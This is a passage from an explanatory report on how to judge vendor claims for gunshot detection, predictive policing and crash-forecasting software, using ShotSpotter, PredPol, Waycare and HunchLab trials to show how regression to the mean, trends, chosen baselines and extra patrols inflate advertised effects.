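The same problem affects a Brookings Institution estimate, quoted by Edgeworth, that 88% of gunfire goes unreported. Researchers reached it by comparing ShotSpotter data with 911 calls. If some of the alerts were fireworks, the comparison would count them as unreported gunfire.

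In the New York records, the false alarm rate for June 2023 therefore ranges from 5%, if every unconfirmed alert was real gunfire, to 87%, if none was. Even the lower figure is about 14 times the 0.36% that Edgeworth found across all customers in 2022. New York may have been unusual, or police departments may not tell the company about most of the alerts they judge unfounded.

Edgeworth tested whether uneven reporting could distort its result. In the 2022 edition of the audit, leaving out the tenth of customers who reported the fewest errors lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the average does not depend on a few customers who report few errors. The test would not reveal a problem common to all customers, and officers who find nothing have no error to report. In an academic critique, Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) conclude that the methods behind the 97% figure lack "a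 reasonable level of scientific rigor".

In its reply to the New York audit, SoundThinking (2024) also argues that confirmed shootings are the wrong measure, and that its system should be judged by whether the police learn of gunfire in real time, respond quickly and save lives. A city could reasonably accept many trips that find nothing to reach one victim sooner. But it still needs to know how often the alerts are wrong to decide how many such trips to accept, especially since officers in New York spent 427 hours that June on alerts they could not confirm.

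#### A contract that ignores false alarms

New York's contract required ShotSpotter to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in each borough, and measured this with a formula:

alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The formula looks like recall, but it counts every alert as a real shooting, so false alerts raise the score. In July 2022, the company sent 95 alerts in Manhattan and missed or dismissed 18 confirmed shootings, for a score of 84%. If its reviewers had also sent 67 alerts for fireworks, the score would have reached 90% and met the target:

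(95 + 67) ÷ (95 + 67 + 18) = 90%

The formula also counts a missed shooting only if the police confirmed it, but counts alerts as correct whether or not the police confirmed them. Across the city, 20% of alerts that month were confirmed. If the share was the same in Manhattan, the system caught 19 confirmed shootings and missed 18, a recall of 51% instead of 84%. This result is far from typical, since Manhattan was the company's worst borough and the company met the target in all five boroughs during the first half of 2023, but it shows how much the score depends on counting unconfirmed alerts as correct. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, the comptroller's office says the contract gave the company "a significant incentive to over-report".

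#### Narrowing the range

One way to interpret a low confirmation rate is to compare it with the rate for 911 calls about gunfire, since missing casings and reluctant witnesses hamper officers in both cases. If officers confirm 13% of alerts and 15% of calls, the alerts are about as reliable as the calls. If they confirm 13% of alerts but 40% of calls, many of the alerts are probably false or concern gunfire that leaves less evidence.

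Police departments often lack the records needed to count false alarms. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University, which evaluated ShotSpotter in Fayetteville, North Carolina, had no confirmation rates and no comparable outcomes for incidents reported only through 911. It did find that police found evidence and victims less often after alerts without a matching 911 call, especially when the sensors had picked up only a few rounds. It suggested giving single-shot alerts a lower priority unless someone also calls 911. Like raising the alarm threshold, this would reduce wasted trips but slow the response to some real shootings.

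A city can also test the system by firing blanks or live rounds at a safe site and setting off fireworks elsewhere, without telling the company's reviewers when or where. The share of shots that trigger an alert is the recall, and the share of fireworks that trigger one is the false positive rate. To work out the false alarm rate, which is the share of alerts that are false, the city would also need to know how many shootings and fireworks the sensors pick up in an ordinary month. With 100 shootings and 2,000 fireworks, a system that sends alerts for 90% of the shootings and 5% of the fireworks would send 90 correct alerts and 100 false ones.

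## Why a fall after installation may have other causes

Vendors tend to rely on simple before-and-after comparisons, and so credit the product with any change that would have happened anyway. The Highway Safety Manual's *Safety Effectiveness Evaluation* (2009), a chapter of the standard American reference for road-safety engineers, calls such comparisons "naïve" and recommends against them.

Eight other explanations can account for all or part of a fall.

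| Other explanation | Sign that it may be at work | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | The agency picked places that had just had a bad spell | A baseline of several years, or the empirical Bayes method |
| Wider trend | Similar places without the product improved too | Subtract their change |
| Season | The two periods cover different months | Compare the same months in several years |
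| Traffic volume | Traffic counts changed | Compare with the crashes expected at the new volume |
| Staffing | Officer-hours changed | Compare areas where staffing changed in the same way |
| Other programmes | Something else began at about the same time | Look at places that had the other programme but not the product |
| Reporting | Minor incidents fell but serious ones did not | Count deaths, serious injuries and other events that nearly always reach the records |
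| Choosing the best result afterwards | The seller quotes one site, month or offence out of many | Ask for every site and the whole period |

### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is the tendency of places chosen because they had an unusually bad period to improve afterwards without any treatment. Crash counts go up and down by chance. The roads with the most crashes in a given year include some that are dangerous and some that just had bad luck, and the bad luck probably won't repeat. If an agency tries a new product on its worst roads, crashes there will probably fall even if the product does nothing.

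*Reliability of Safety Management Methods* (Srinivasan, Gross and Bahar, 2016), a guide for the US Federal Highway Administration, uses ten years of simulated crashes to show that crash counts can change at sites that had no treatment. Crashes at 50 high-crash sites fell 30%, from 338 in the first five years to 237 in the next five. Over the same periods, crashes at 50 low-crash sites rose 22%, from 180 to 219.

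Police departments pick places in a similar way. In Crosstown's *Why did crime decline in Sylmar?* (2019), the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) describes predictive policing as working out "what areas have an uptick" and sending officers there. An area that has just had an uptick is more likely than most to improve by itself. A whole city can also improve by itself after a rise in crime. PredPol (2013) announced that burglary and other major crimes had dropped in Alhambra, California, within six months of the software's launch there, after several years of rising crime in the region. The rise makes the drop look more impressive, but it could also mean that Alhambra bought the software near a peak.

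### The empirical Bayes method

Road-safety researchers correct for regression to the mean with the empirical Bayes method. It estimates how many crashes a site would have in an average period, with good and bad luck evened out, by combining the site's own record with the record of similar sites:

E = w·m + (1 − w)·x

w = 1 ÷ (1 + k·m)

- **x** is the number of crashes the site had in the period before treatment.
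- **m** is the number that a typical site of the same kind would have had in that period. Analysts calculate it with a safety performance function, an equation that relates crashes to traffic volume and road features, which they fit to records from many untreated sites.
- **k**, the overdispersion parameter, measures how much the long-run averages of seemingly similar sites differ from each other.
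- **w** is the weight on m, between 0 and 1.
- **E** is the expected number of crashes at this site.

The weight w is the share of the variation in crash counts between sites that is due to luck. If crashes happen independently, luck contributes a variance of about m, and real differences between the sites add k·m². The weight is therefore m ÷ (m + k·m²), which simplifies to the formula above. If similar sites really are alike, k is close to zero and the estimate stays close to m. If they differ a great deal, k is large and the site's own record counts for more.

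Suppose a road segment had 16 crashes last year, a typical segment of its kind had 10, and k is 0.1:

w = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.5

E = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 16 = 13

Without any treatment, the segment should have about 13 crashes next year, down 19% from 16. If the agency installs a product and then counts 12 crashes, the seller can advertise a 25% reduction from 16, but the reduction from the expected 13 is 8%.

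A longer baseline reduces the problem. If the same segment had 80 crashes in five years and a typical segment had 50, w drops to one sixth and E is 75, or 15 a year. The expected fall without treatment is then only 6%. For the same reason, the Federal Highway Administration advises agencies to take the simpler precaution of averaging the latest three to five years of crashes, provided that traffic and the road have not changed.

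If the period after treatment is longer or busier than the one before, analysts multiply E by the ratio of the equation's predicted crashes after treatment to its predicted crashes before. They then compare the result with the number of crashes that occurred after treatment. The Highway Safety Manual adds a small correction for bias and a formula for the margin of error.

An agency without a suitable equation can use a variant called the method of moments, which needs only the counts from a group of similar untreated sites. The average of these counts gives m, and their variance should be about m + k·m², so k is (variance − m) ÷ m². A group with an average of 10 and a variance of 20 gives the k of 0.1 used above. An analyst could apply the same arithmetic to burglaries on similar city blocks.

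In the simulation by Srinivasan and colleagues, the empirical Bayes method estimated the change at the 50 high-crash sites at about 1%, instead of 30%. The estimates also differed on real roads. After Connecticut improved the markings and signs on 89 rural curves, the simple comparison gave a 24% reduction in crashes and empirical Bayes gave 18%. For crashes with injuries or deaths, the figures were 42% and 25%. Nobody knows the true effect on those curves, but a seller who used the simple comparison would have claimed a larger reduction.

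The method can't separate the effect of a product from that of another programme that started at the same sites in the same month, and it depends on finding sites that really are similar. A mixed model, which is a single regression that estimates differences between sites together with the effect of the treatment, may be better. It gave the least biased results in most tests in a later simulation study, *Reliable crash analysis*. For a buyer, whether the seller used either method matters more than which one they used.

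### Wider trends

A product can appear to work because crime or crashes were falling everywhere. The LAPD's Operation LASER concentrated patrols on selected zones to reduce violent crime. According to the LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected LAPD Data-Driven Policing Strategies*, violent crime fell by 5% in those zones from 2017 to 2018 and by 4% in the rest of the same police areas. The programme can therefore account for at most one percentage point of the fall.

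National changes have been larger than that in recent years. The table gives rounded changes in crime, from the FBI's annual estimates, and in road deaths, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The last figure for road deaths is from an early estimate.

| United States | 2022 to 2023 | 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Murders | −12% | −15% |
| Violent crimes | −3% | −4% |
| Car thefts | +13% | −19% |
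| Road deaths | −4% | −4% |

Suppose a city followed these trends exactly and bought forecasting software that did nothing. If the software went live on 1 January 2023, the seller could report in early 2025 that murders had fallen by 25% in two years, although car thefts would have risen by 13% in the first year. If it went live on 1 January 2024 instead, car thefts would have fallen by 19% in the first year, and the software would have appeared to reduce them.

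Road deaths kept falling in 2025 and were about 8% lower in the first half than in the same period of 2024. Crash-forecasting software installed at the start of 2025 could therefore have seemed to reduce deaths even if it had no effect, although the total number of crashes doesn't always rise or fall with deaths.

National figures are only a first check, because cities differ. A better comparison uses similar places nearby. The Highway Safety Manual stresses that crash counts in the treated and comparison places should have moved together from year to year before the treatment began. If they did not, there is little reason to expect them to do so afterwards. A comparison group does not correct for regression to the mean if the agency chose the treated places because of a period of unusually high crash counts and the comparison places had no such period.

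### Season and traffic volume

Burglaries, shootings and crashes all vary with the time of year, so comparing different months can mislead, as the dispute over response times in Chicago showed. Waycare's 2018 pilot in Las Vegas also had different months in its before and after periods. Comparing the same months a year apart helps, but using several earlier years is safer, because any single year may have had a harsh winter or a large event.

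Traffic volume affects the number of crashes more than almost anything else, but a common way of correcting for it is flawed. Many agencies divide crashes by traffic to get a crash rate, which assumes that doubling the traffic doubles the crashes. The increase is usually smaller. In a hypothetical example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a road has 9 crashes with 5,000 vehicles a day and 12 with 10,000. Crashes rise by a third, but the rate per vehicle falls by a third. A seller could therefore report a falling crash rate on a road with growing traffic even if the product had no effect. A safety performance function avoids this error because it can account for crashes rising more slowly than traffic.

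The choice of correction can change the estimated reduction considerably. Srinivasan and colleagues compared dividing by traffic with empirical Bayes in 31 results from seven road-safety studies. Dividing by traffic gave a larger reduction in 23 of them, and in 13 of those the reduction was more than 1.25 times as large.

### Staffing, other programmes and reporting

A department that buys new software often has new money and may also be using it to hire officers. An agency can test for this by checking whether crime fell most where and when officers used the product most. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General tried this for Operation LASER. In the first quarter of 2018, patrol time in the zones was 23% higher than a year earlier and violent crime was 2% lower. In the fourth quarter, patrol time was 17% lower and violent crime was 9% lower. If patrols had been the main cause of the fall,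 violent crime should have dropped more in the quarter when patrol time increased.

The test needs reliable records of use. When the inspector general tried it on PredPol, two systems gave incompatible totals for the time officers spent in the flagged boxes. For the Devonshire area in 2018, one recorded 3,877 hours and the other 901. For the Harbor area, the first recorded 9 hours and the second 373. The inspector general gave up on a detailed analysis and could not draw conclusions about whether PredPol reduced crime.

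Police departments also tend to start several programmes at once. LAPD's *A Day without Crime* (2014), a press release about the Foothill area, gives PredPol part of the credit for a long fall in crime. It also credits investigative software from Palantir, mapping tools from another company, a coalition working on gangs, community groups, the California Highway Patrol and several specialist police units. Nobody could work out PredPol's share of the fall from Foothill's crime count alone. The agency should record when each programme started and look for places that had the other programmes but not the software.

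Changes in reporting can raise or lower the figures. If a city closes a police station counter or makes people file reports online, some may stop reporting minor thefts, and recorded crime will fall. A product can also change the records. Waycare's *Nevada Highway Patrol customer case study* mentions misreported locations and under-reporting as problems before the patrol adopted Waycare's software. If the software fixed them, recorded crashes could have risen on some stretches of road while the real number stayed the same, making the product look worse than it was.

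### Results chosen afterwards

A seller with many customers can always find one that did well. In the Sylmar neighbourhood of Los Angeles, burglaries fell 43%, from 250 in 2017 to 143 in 2018, and Crosstown reports that the LAPD presented places like it as evidence for predictive policing. But PredPol was available across the department, including in neighbourhoods where crime rose. At the time of the inspector general's review, the LAPD was using it only to forecast car theft and burglary or theft from vehicles, not break-ins at homes or shops.

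The same thing happens with road segments. Waycare reports a 47% drop in incidents at one site in Nevada, alongside the 17% reduction in crashes from its 2018 pilot. If both figures cover the same period and kind of event, the other sites must have improved by less than 17% on average.

Sellers can also choose the period. *Predictive Policing Technology Dramatically Reducing Crime in Large & Small Communities*, a PredPol press release, uses a different one for each customer:

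- Foothill: January 2013 to January 2014
- Atlanta: five months after deployment
- Alhambra: everything since January 2013, plus a record low in the single month of May 2014
- Norcross, Georgia: four months after deployment

A company may have a good reason for choosing the period it reports, such as the date of the launch. But if it can stop counting whenever it likes, it can stop at a low point. PredPol announced in 2013 that burglaries and car thefts in its first two cities, Los Angeles and Santa Cruz, had fallen by 12–25% within six months. Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* points out that crime in Santa Cruz rose by 20% from 2011 to 2012, when the software was in its second year there.

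A seller could also quote a true figure for one type of event and leave out a rise in another. Researchers studied the effect of red-light cameras at 24 junctions in Arizona. On the approaches with cameras in Scottsdale, left-turn crashes fell by 45% but rear-end crashes rose by 41%, according to the empirical Bayes estimates in Srinivasan and colleagues.

### PredPol in Foothill

PredPol's best-known early figure was a 13% fall in crime in Foothill in the four months after the software arrived in November 2011. On the company's chart, this was about one fewer crime per day.

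Motherboard's *Minority Retort* objects that crime fell by as much as 16% in other LAPD divisions without the software. This is a fair warning about how much divisions vary, but it isn't a proper comparison, because the figures compare 2011 with 2010 and the software was in use for less than two months of that time. The 16% is also the largest fall among the other divisions, and their average would be more relevant.

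The citywide trend explains only a little of the 13%. *Crime in L.A. down for 10th straight year in 2012, city says* (Winton, 2013) reports that total crime in Los Angeles fell by 1.4% in 2012 and burglary by 6.4%. Foothill's own trend explains more. According to the LAPD's press release, crime there had fallen every year since 2009, two years before PredPol, and by 23% in total up to 2013. That is about 6% a year, so if the trend had continued, a comparison with the previous year would have shown nearly half of the advertised fall.

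The 13% fall also includes days when officers weren't using the software's predictions, because Foothill was the site of a controlled trial at the time. The trial ran from 7 November 2011 to 27 April 2012, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews research on crime programmes. Mohler et al. (2015), who ran it, decided at random each day whether all of the division's officers would get a map from the software or one from a human analyst. The trial's comparison between the two kinds of day is much better evidence of the software's effect than the fall in the division as a whole.

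In later figures, the apparent effect depends heavily on the year examined. By Techdirt's count, burglaries in Foothill dropped from 668 in 2011 to 494 in 2012, a much larger fall than in the city as a whole, which counts in PredPol's favour. In 2013 they rose to 544, although the software was still in use. Car thefts followed the same pattern, falling 11% from 712 to 634 in 2012 and then rising 10% to 700 in 2013.

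### PredPol in Atlanta

The Atlanta figures are stronger because they include a comparison. The city's police began using PredPol in two of their six zones in July 2013. Police Chief Magazine's *Predictive Policing in Action in Atlanta, Georgia* reports the change from the previous 90 days to the first 90 days of use. PredPol's *Atlanta crime rate reduced by 19% with Predictive Policing* (2014) gives slightly different numbers.

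| | Two zones with PredPol | Four zones without it |
|---|---|---|
| Police Chief Magazine | −8% and −9% | +1% to +8% |
| PredPol | −7% and −9% | No change in one, +4% to +9% in three |

In this case, the before-and-after figure understates the apparent benefit because crime rose in most of the city between spring and late summer. The two zones did 7 to 18 percentage points better than the others, depending on the zones and version compared. Season and citywide trends are unlikely to explain this gap unless they affected the zones differently.

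Chance is harder to rule out with only six zones. There are 15 ways to pick two zones out of six, so if the software had no effect and the police had picked the zones at random, the chosen zones would have had the two best results one time in 15. The result is some evidence that the software worked, but a city that runs several pilots a year will see one like it by luck before long.

The police probably didn't pick the zones at random. If they started with the two zones that had the worst spring, regression to the mean would produce a fall in those zones and not in the others. The counts for the same 90-day periods in 2010, 2011 and 2012 would show whether spring 2013 was unusually bad there and how much the zones' counts usually diverge in one summer.

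Atlanta extended the software to the whole city in November 2013, which ended the comparison after about four months. The 19% in the title of PredPol's post is a separate figure, which the company's press release describes as the fall in total crime "five months after deployment". A reader would need to know whether those five months began in July or November and what the police compared them with. In a reply to Lipton's public-records request, *Predictive policing software*, the Atlanta police said that they stopped using PredPol in 2016.

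### Nevada's Road to Zero programme

Sometimes an outside event rules out a before-and-after comparison. Waycare and Nevada agencies ran a second, longer programme in the Las Vegas area from October 2019 to December 2020, a period that included the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The National Safety Council's Road to Zero programme provided a grant. According to Roads & Bridges' *Southern Nevada collaboration leverages predictive AI to reduce speeds, crashes* (2021), they concentrated on three high-risk stretches of Interstate 15 and US 95, where state troopers parked from time to time and electronic signs reminded drivers of the speed limit. Waycare reported 18% fewer primary crashes and a 43% drop in the share of drivers who were speeding.

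The pandemic sharply reduced traffic in the middle of the programme. Carey (2021), in *Nevada AI trial sees reduction in crashes and speeding*, quotes Waycare's explanation that the "precipitous drop in traffic volumes" made it impossible to compare 2020 with 2019 without skewing the results. The company was right to avoid that comparison, which would have attributed the effect of the lockdown to its software. Instead, for each month, it compared crashes on the chosen stretches during preventive activity with crashes there at other times. The partners also suspended the programme from 28 March to 19 May 2020.

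This design compares days with and without activity on the same roads in the same month. It therefore matters little that the agencies picked those roads for their bad records. The comparison also controls for the season and most of the long-term trend. The pandemic still distorts the results somewhat in March and May, when traffic changed from week to week. But the days without activity in those months include the suspension, when traffic was especially light, so this probably made the programme look worse.

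What the comparison can't rule out is that the hours with patrols differed from the hours without them. Suppose that, on one of these stretches, there are 2 crashes per 100 hours in the rush hour and 1 per 100 hours at other times, and that patrols have no effect. If 40% of the hours with patrols are in the rush hour, against 70% of the hours without, the crash rates per 100 hours are:

With patrols: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4

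Without patrols: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7

That is an 18% reduction from scheduling alone. Scheduling could equally hide some of the benefit. If troopers patrolled when the software forecast the most danger, as intended, those hours would have had more crashes even without patrols, and the true benefit would be larger than 18%.

Troopers' other duties could also distort the result. On a day of heavy rain and many crashes, they may be too busy to park by the road as a deterrent. The hours with the most crashes would then count as hours without patrols, making patrols seem to prevent more crashes than they did. If a trooper leaves the post to attend a crash nearby, the result also depends on whether that crash counts as happening during the patrol or after it.

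The hours without activity were not free of Waycare's influence either. Insurance Journal (2018) reports that the agencies were already using the software about a year before the new programme began. The first pilot covered northbound Interstate 15 as far as Russell Road, and one of the new programme's three stretches was also on northbound Interstate 15, near Russell Road. Drivers who had learned to expect a trooper there may have slowed down even when the post was empty, which would make the difference between hours with and without activity too small.

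Measured average speeds fell by two miles per hour, and slower traffic tends to crash less, so some benefit is plausible. But the speed measurements are subject to the same doubt about which hours had patrols, and the size of the crash reduction remains uncertain. A buyer could estimate the reduction more precisely using the programme's records of when every preventive activity started and ended, and when and where every crash happened. An analyst could then compare crashes in hours with and without a patrol on the same stretch of road, on the same weekday, at the same time of day and in similar weather.

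## Separating the effect of the forecast from the effect of extra patrols

Even if Nevada's patrols and warning signs did cut crashes by 18%, that would not show that Waycare's forecasts helped. Drivers brake for a parked patrol car wherever it is, and a passing patrol can deter a burglar on a street that no software flagged. A vendor that compares areas with both software and extra patrols to areas with neither measures their combined effect, and the patrols could account for all of it.

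### Patrols at crime hot spots

Police can reduce crime by patrolling hot spots picked from old crime reports. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which 80% of police interventions at hot spots brought noteworthy falls in crime and disorder. In one earlier Philadelphia experiment, new recruits patrolled 60 hot spots on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues) reports that these places had 23% fewer crimes than 60 similar ones without the patrols. The researchers had found all 120 places by ranking locations on three years of crime counts, with more weight on recent years, which can be done in a spreadsheet.

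Offenders' accounts also suggest that visible patrols work. Ratcliffe and colleagues describe a survey in which more than 130 offenders said what they would do if two police cars drove past within a short time. Of these, 63% said they would wait or go elsewhere, and another 23% said they would drop their plans until at least the next day. If most offenders only move, crime falls more on the patrolled street than in the city as a whole.

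Readers can easily mistake evidence about patrols for evidence about software. Lee's review of 161 studies of place-based prediction rated six as the strongest, according to the National Academies. In one of the six, a 2008 trial by Braga and Bond, crime fell by 19.8%. Police identified hot spots from emergency calls and local knowledge, such as officers' opinions. The trial then compared intensive police work at some hot spots with routine patrol at others. It is good evidence for intensive work at hot spots, but it does not show that a city needs an algorithm to find them. In another of the six, a 2021 trial by Carter and colleagues, every 10.4 minutes of policing reduced the estimated cost of crime and other social harm by $38.60. That is an estimate of the effect of patrol time, and the same minutes in places officers had picked by hand might have achieved as much.

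### Keeping the patrol hours equal

To find out what a forecast adds, an agency has to keep the amount of patrolling the same and change only how it chooses where to patrol. In the invented example below, a city has four similar districts and adds patrols to three of them.

| District | Extra patrol hours a week | Who or what chooses the places | Burglaries in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | – | 100 |
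| B | 200 | Sergeants and officers, as usual | 94 |
| C | 200 | An analyst with a map of past burglaries | 91 |
| D | 200 | Forecasting software | 90 |

The seller can compare D with A and advertise a 10% reduction, or ten burglaries prevented. But the city could have prevented six of those ten by adding patrols in the usual way, and nine by also giving the officers an analyst's map. The software itself prevents one more burglary if the city already has an analyst, and four more if it doesn't.

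Few field trials have made exactly this comparison. The table shows what the main ones compared.

| Place | With the forecast | Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Officers' spare time in boxes that software chose | Officers' spare time in boxes that analysts chose | The forecast |
| Shreveport | Overtime operations in forecast hot spots | Overtime operations at recent clusters of crime | The forecast, mixed with differences in tactics and hours |
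| Philadelphia | A dedicated patrol car in forecast squares | Ordinary policing | The forecast and the car together |
| Chicago | People on a list of those at high risk | Similar people not on the list | The list and whatever the police did with it |
| Milan | Patrols with forecasts about known robbers | Another police force's ordinary patrols | The forecast and the team that prepared it |

### Software against analysts in Los Angeles and Kent

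The Los Angeles trial began in Foothill and also covered the North Hollywood and Southwest divisions. Each day, an analyst and PredPol's earthquake-style model separately marked 20 boxes per shift, each 150 metres square. A random draw then decided which map the officers would get. The maps looked identical, and the officers did not know which they had. They spent any free time in the boxes, an average of 617 minutes on software days and 552 on analyst days. Mohler and colleagues counted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles across each whole division over 510 days.

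In Kent, England, researchers compared the accuracy of the two methods without sending any patrols, so the results cannot show whether the software reduces crime. The table gives the share of crimes that fell inside each method's boxes when officers were not using that method's map.

| | Software | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% |

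The software was clearly more accurate, but the evidence that it reduced crime is much weaker. According to the paper's abstract, patrols using the software's forecasts led to an average 7.4% reduction in crime, whereas patrols using the analysts' maps had no significant effect. The 7.4% figure compares patrolling the software's boxes with not patrolling them, so it doesn't measure how much better the software did than the analysts.

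Mohler and colleagues reached it by comparing days with more and less patrol time. On software days, each extra 1,000 minutes in the boxes went with 0.98 fewer crimes in the division. On analyst days, it went with 0.47 fewer. At the trial's average of about 620 minutes a day, or 4,340 a week, this gives:

Software: 4.34 × 0.98 = 4.3 fewer crimes a week

Analysts: 4.34 × 0.47 = 2.0 fewer crimes a week

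Mohler and colleagues estimate that a division would have had about 58 of these crimes a week without patrols in the boxes. The reductions are therefore 7.4% with the software and 3.5% with the analysts, so the software's advantage is only about 4%. The published standard errors imply a 95% range for that advantage from 14% fewer crimes with the software to 6% more. Only one reduction was statistically significant by the usual threshold, but chance could easily produce the gap between them.

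The 7.4% figure is also weak because the random draw determined which map officers used, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went when they had time, and they have more free time on quiet days. Some of the link between more patrol and less crime may therefore exist because low crime allows more patrol.

Comparing all software days with all analyst days avoids this problem, and the paper gives the necessary counts. (For analyst days in Southwest, the total comes from the accuracy test, because the results for live patrols leave out some shifts.)

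| Division | Software days | Crimes a day | Analyst days | Crimes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 | 5.6 | 62 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 70 | 8.7 | 82 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 117 | 8.4 | 117 | 8.4 |

The software days had 1,938 crimes, 1% fewer than the 1,958 expected at the analyst-day rates. Chance could shift that result by about six percentage points in either direction, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. The trial might also understate the benefit if a patrol on a software day still deterred offenders the next day, when officers may have had the analyst's map. Mohler and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, citing evidence that a patrol's effect lasts about two hours.

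A small effect would make sense given how little crime the boxes contained. In Southwest, preventing every crime in the software's boxes would have cut the division's total by 4.7%. To achieve a 7.4% reduction, patrols would also have had to prevent a good deal of crime outside the boxes. Mohler and colleagues suggest this could happen because an offender who sees an officer may lie low for a few hours. But when officers patrolled the boxes in Southwest, the share of crime inside them fell only from 4.7% to 3.9%. It seems unlikely that the patrols had a much larger effect elsewhere.

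The analysts may also have been easy to beat. In Southwest, random boxes would have caught 1.0% of crimes and the analyst's caught 2.1%, but marking the places with the most crimes in the previous seven days would have caught 2.9%. The software used a full year of data, and on average 97% of its boxes were in the same place the next day and 62% were still there a month later. A map of the past year's crime, which any department can draw, might therefore have come close to matching it. Mohler and colleagues cite studies in which similar models beat ordinary hot-spot maps, but those studies tested the models on past data. At the National Academies workshop, Ratcliffe described a Swedish study in which adding other information improved the predictions, but past crimes alone did "a really good job".

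The paper discloses that two of its seven authors had founded PredPol and three sat on its advisory board. The other two worked for the police forces in the trial. A random draw and identical-looking maps protect well against bias in the data, but not against bias in choosing which result goes in the abstract.

Software that only matched the analysts could still be worth having because it would save staff time. Each of the three analysts in Los Angeles spent 1.5 to 2 hours a day choosing boxes. But a city should not pay for that saving as if it were a reduction in crime.

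### Forecast maps against ordinary crime maps in Shreveport

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own forecasting model. It used past crimes, disorder calls, juvenile arrests and seasonal patterns to flag 400-foot squares at high risk of property crime. The department matched six districts on their crime levels and randomly assigned three to use the forecasts. The other three kept using maps of recent crime clusters. Both groups had overtime money for special operations, so the type of map was meant to be almost the only difference between them.

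RAND, a US research organisation, reported the results in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). From June to December 2012, property crime was 11% lower than a year earlier in the forecast districts and 7% lower in the others. The difference was 16 crimes per district, with a standard error of 54. RAND found no statistical evidence that the forecasts had reduced crime. With so few districts, only a fall of about 30% or more would have been distinguishable from normal variation.

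A supporter of forecasting could quote a much better number from the same report. In the first four months, two of the forecast districts had 35% less property crime per month relative to their comparison districts, and the result was statistically significant. But the third forecast district, which had the same kind of map, showed no such fall. The police also worked differently there:

| | The two districts with a fall | The district without one |
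|---|---|---|
| Overtime over seven months | About 4,060 hours, or 2,030 per district | About 1,170 hours |
| Main targets | People with serious criminal records, suspicious activity | Drugs, truancy |
| Supervision | A dedicated sergeant | A supervisor with other duties |
| After a property crime in a flagged square | Officers questioned neighbours and witnesses | Officers patrolled when they had no calls to answer |

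If the 35% difference was a real effect, the extra patrol hours and the tactics explain it better than the forecasts, which all three districts had. But it may not have been real. RAND found the pattern by searching through months and districts after the main result was negative, and crime in the two groups had diverged by as much several times in the previous five years.

The timing is also odd, because overtime in the forecast districts dropped from 1,144 hours in August to 410 in September, the month when those districts did best against their comparison districts. RAND suggests the cause could be a delayed effect of the summer patrols, a switch to maps with daily updates, or chance.

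Officers may have learned little from the forecasts. The flagged squares hardly changed from month to month, and RAND's researchers heard officers say, when they saw a new map, that they already knew where the hot spots were. Those officers thought the value came from the focused patrols, which gave them time to talk to residents and collect information. The forecast districts spent slightly less on their operations, but that does not show whether the maps prevented crime.

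### Three ways of policing a forecast in Philadelphia

Ratcliffe and colleagues wanted to know what police should do in places that software has flagged. They used HunchLab, the product that later became ResourceRouter. Each day it picked three squares, 500 feet on a side, in each of 20 police districts. The researchers randomly assigned five districts to each of four conditions:

- Supervisors told officers about the squares at roll-call and asked them to pay attention to them when they could.
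- Officers got the same briefing, and a marked car patrolled only the squares.
- Officers got the same briefing, and an unmarked car, often with plain-clothes officers, patrolled only the squares.
- Police worked as usual, without access to the forecasts.

The property-crime phase ran from 8am to 4pm each day for three months in summer 2015. The researchers counted crimes in the flagged squares and the squares immediately around them, because the cars had to drive through both.

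| Response | Property crime compared with ordinary policing | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing only | 11% more | 57% fewer to 175% more |
| Briefing and unmarked car | 13% more | 57% fewer to 184% more |
| Briefing and marked car | 31% fewer | 73% fewer to 78% more |

The 31% reduction in crime that people quote is the best single estimate, but so few crimes happen in such small areas that the data are also compatible with a large increase. Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that the reduction represented three crimes in three months across three patrolled squares. One car working eight hours a day for 90 days puts in 720 hours, so if the estimate is right, the police used about 240 car-hours for each crime they prevented. The patrols may also have reduced crime after the cars left, since the estimate for the next eight hours was a 40% reduction, but that result was uncertain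 too.

A second phase the following winter covered violent crime. Areas under each of the three responses had somewhat more violent crime than areas under ordinary policing, but the numbers were so low that Ratcliffe and colleagues drew no conclusion from the difference.

Even a precise estimate of a 31% reduction would not show that HunchLab's forecast worked, because the figure compares districts that had both the forecast and an extra marked car with districts that had neither. No district sent a marked car to places that an analyst had chosen, so the forecast's effect cannot be separated from the car's. The districts that had the forecast without a car showed no reduction, which suggests that the visible car caused the reduction, but the ranges are so wide that this evidence is weak.

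The trial probably also made HunchLab less accurate than it would be in normal use. The software had to pick three squares in every district, including quiet ones, and the researchers allowed some randomness in its choices so that officers would not get bored visiting the same blocks.

The same question about patrols applies to SoundThinking's figures for ResourceRouter. To credit the software with any of Rocky Mount's 25% fall in crime, a reader would need to know how often officers were already visiting similar places, and what happened to crime in a city that added such visits without the software.

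### Chicago's list of people at risk

In 2013, Chicago tried forecasting which people, rather than which places, would be involved in gun violence. The police listed the 426 people with the highest estimated risk and referred them to local commanders for preventive action. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, compared the people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

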